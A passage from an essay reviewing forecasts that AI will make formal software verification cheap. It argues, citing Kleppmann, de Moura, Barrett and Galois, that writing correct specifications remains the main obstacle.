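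De Moura also claims that combining verified components gives a system that is "guaranteed correct by construction". That is true only if the components' specifications fit together and cover everything that matters. The memory bug in the Lean runtime beneath a verified compression library shows how one component's assumption about another can fail. As Lean's creator, de Moura has an interest in its adoption, but he argues that the proof checker should be open source and independent of the company that supplies the AI.

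The most specific optimistic forecast is Kleppmann's *Prediction* (December 2025), which argues that AI will soon make formal proof much cheaper, and that the main difficulty will then be writing the right specification. Cheaper proofs would change the calculation for developers, most of whom, he explains, avoid formal proof because they expect bugs to cost them less, partly because users bear much of the cost of bugs.

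The evidence since then largely supports the first part of his forecast. Proofs for cryptographic code now take much less work to produce, and the team that verified Signal's protocol spent most of its effort on specifications. Kleppmann also imagines that people will stop reading AI-generated code, just as they don't read the machine code a compiler produces. That comparison is weaker because a compiler starts from a program with a fairly precise meaning, while an agent often starts from a vague request and may change the theorem as it works.

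Others expect proof to reach ordinary software soon. Metz reported in *The New York Times* in November 2026 that &Truth, a company co-founded by the Stanford professor Clark Barrett, is building AI to verify software in hours or days instead of years. Barrett's main evidence is AI's recent success in proving difficult mathematical conjectures with Lean. But a conjecture is already an exact statement of what to prove, and Metz points out that for software, someone has to write that statement first.

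Galois, which does formal verification for customers, makes a security case for proof in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*. Mozilla used AI to find and fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Attackers can use similar tools and need only one bug, while defenders have to find them all. This is a good reason to prove that certain kinds of bug are absent, but Galois goes too far when it calls proof "the last patch you need". Even seL4 needed patches in 2026 for faults outside its proofs. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* also admits that precise definitions of what programs in major languages mean still need work.

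Galois has also published a more sceptical article, *Specifications Don't Exist*. It imagines aliens who will spare humanity only if people verify the GCC compiler within a year, which they manage with enough money and mathematicians. For most real systems, the article argues, the specification itself is the problem, and more money may not solve it. Keles makes a similar point in a blog post. Algorithms, protocols and data formats often have formal specifications, but for most programs "the implementation is the specification", which leaves nothing separate to verify the code against.

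This is the most serious doubt about V, because making proofs easier to produce doesn't resolve it. It applies most strongly to complete specifications. Much of the job of nanokrnl, the successor to the 38-minute kernel, is to match Windows' behavior, documented or not, and nobody is likely to write all of that down. But its developers could specify, and try to prove, that one process can never use another's handles, without describing the rest of Windows.
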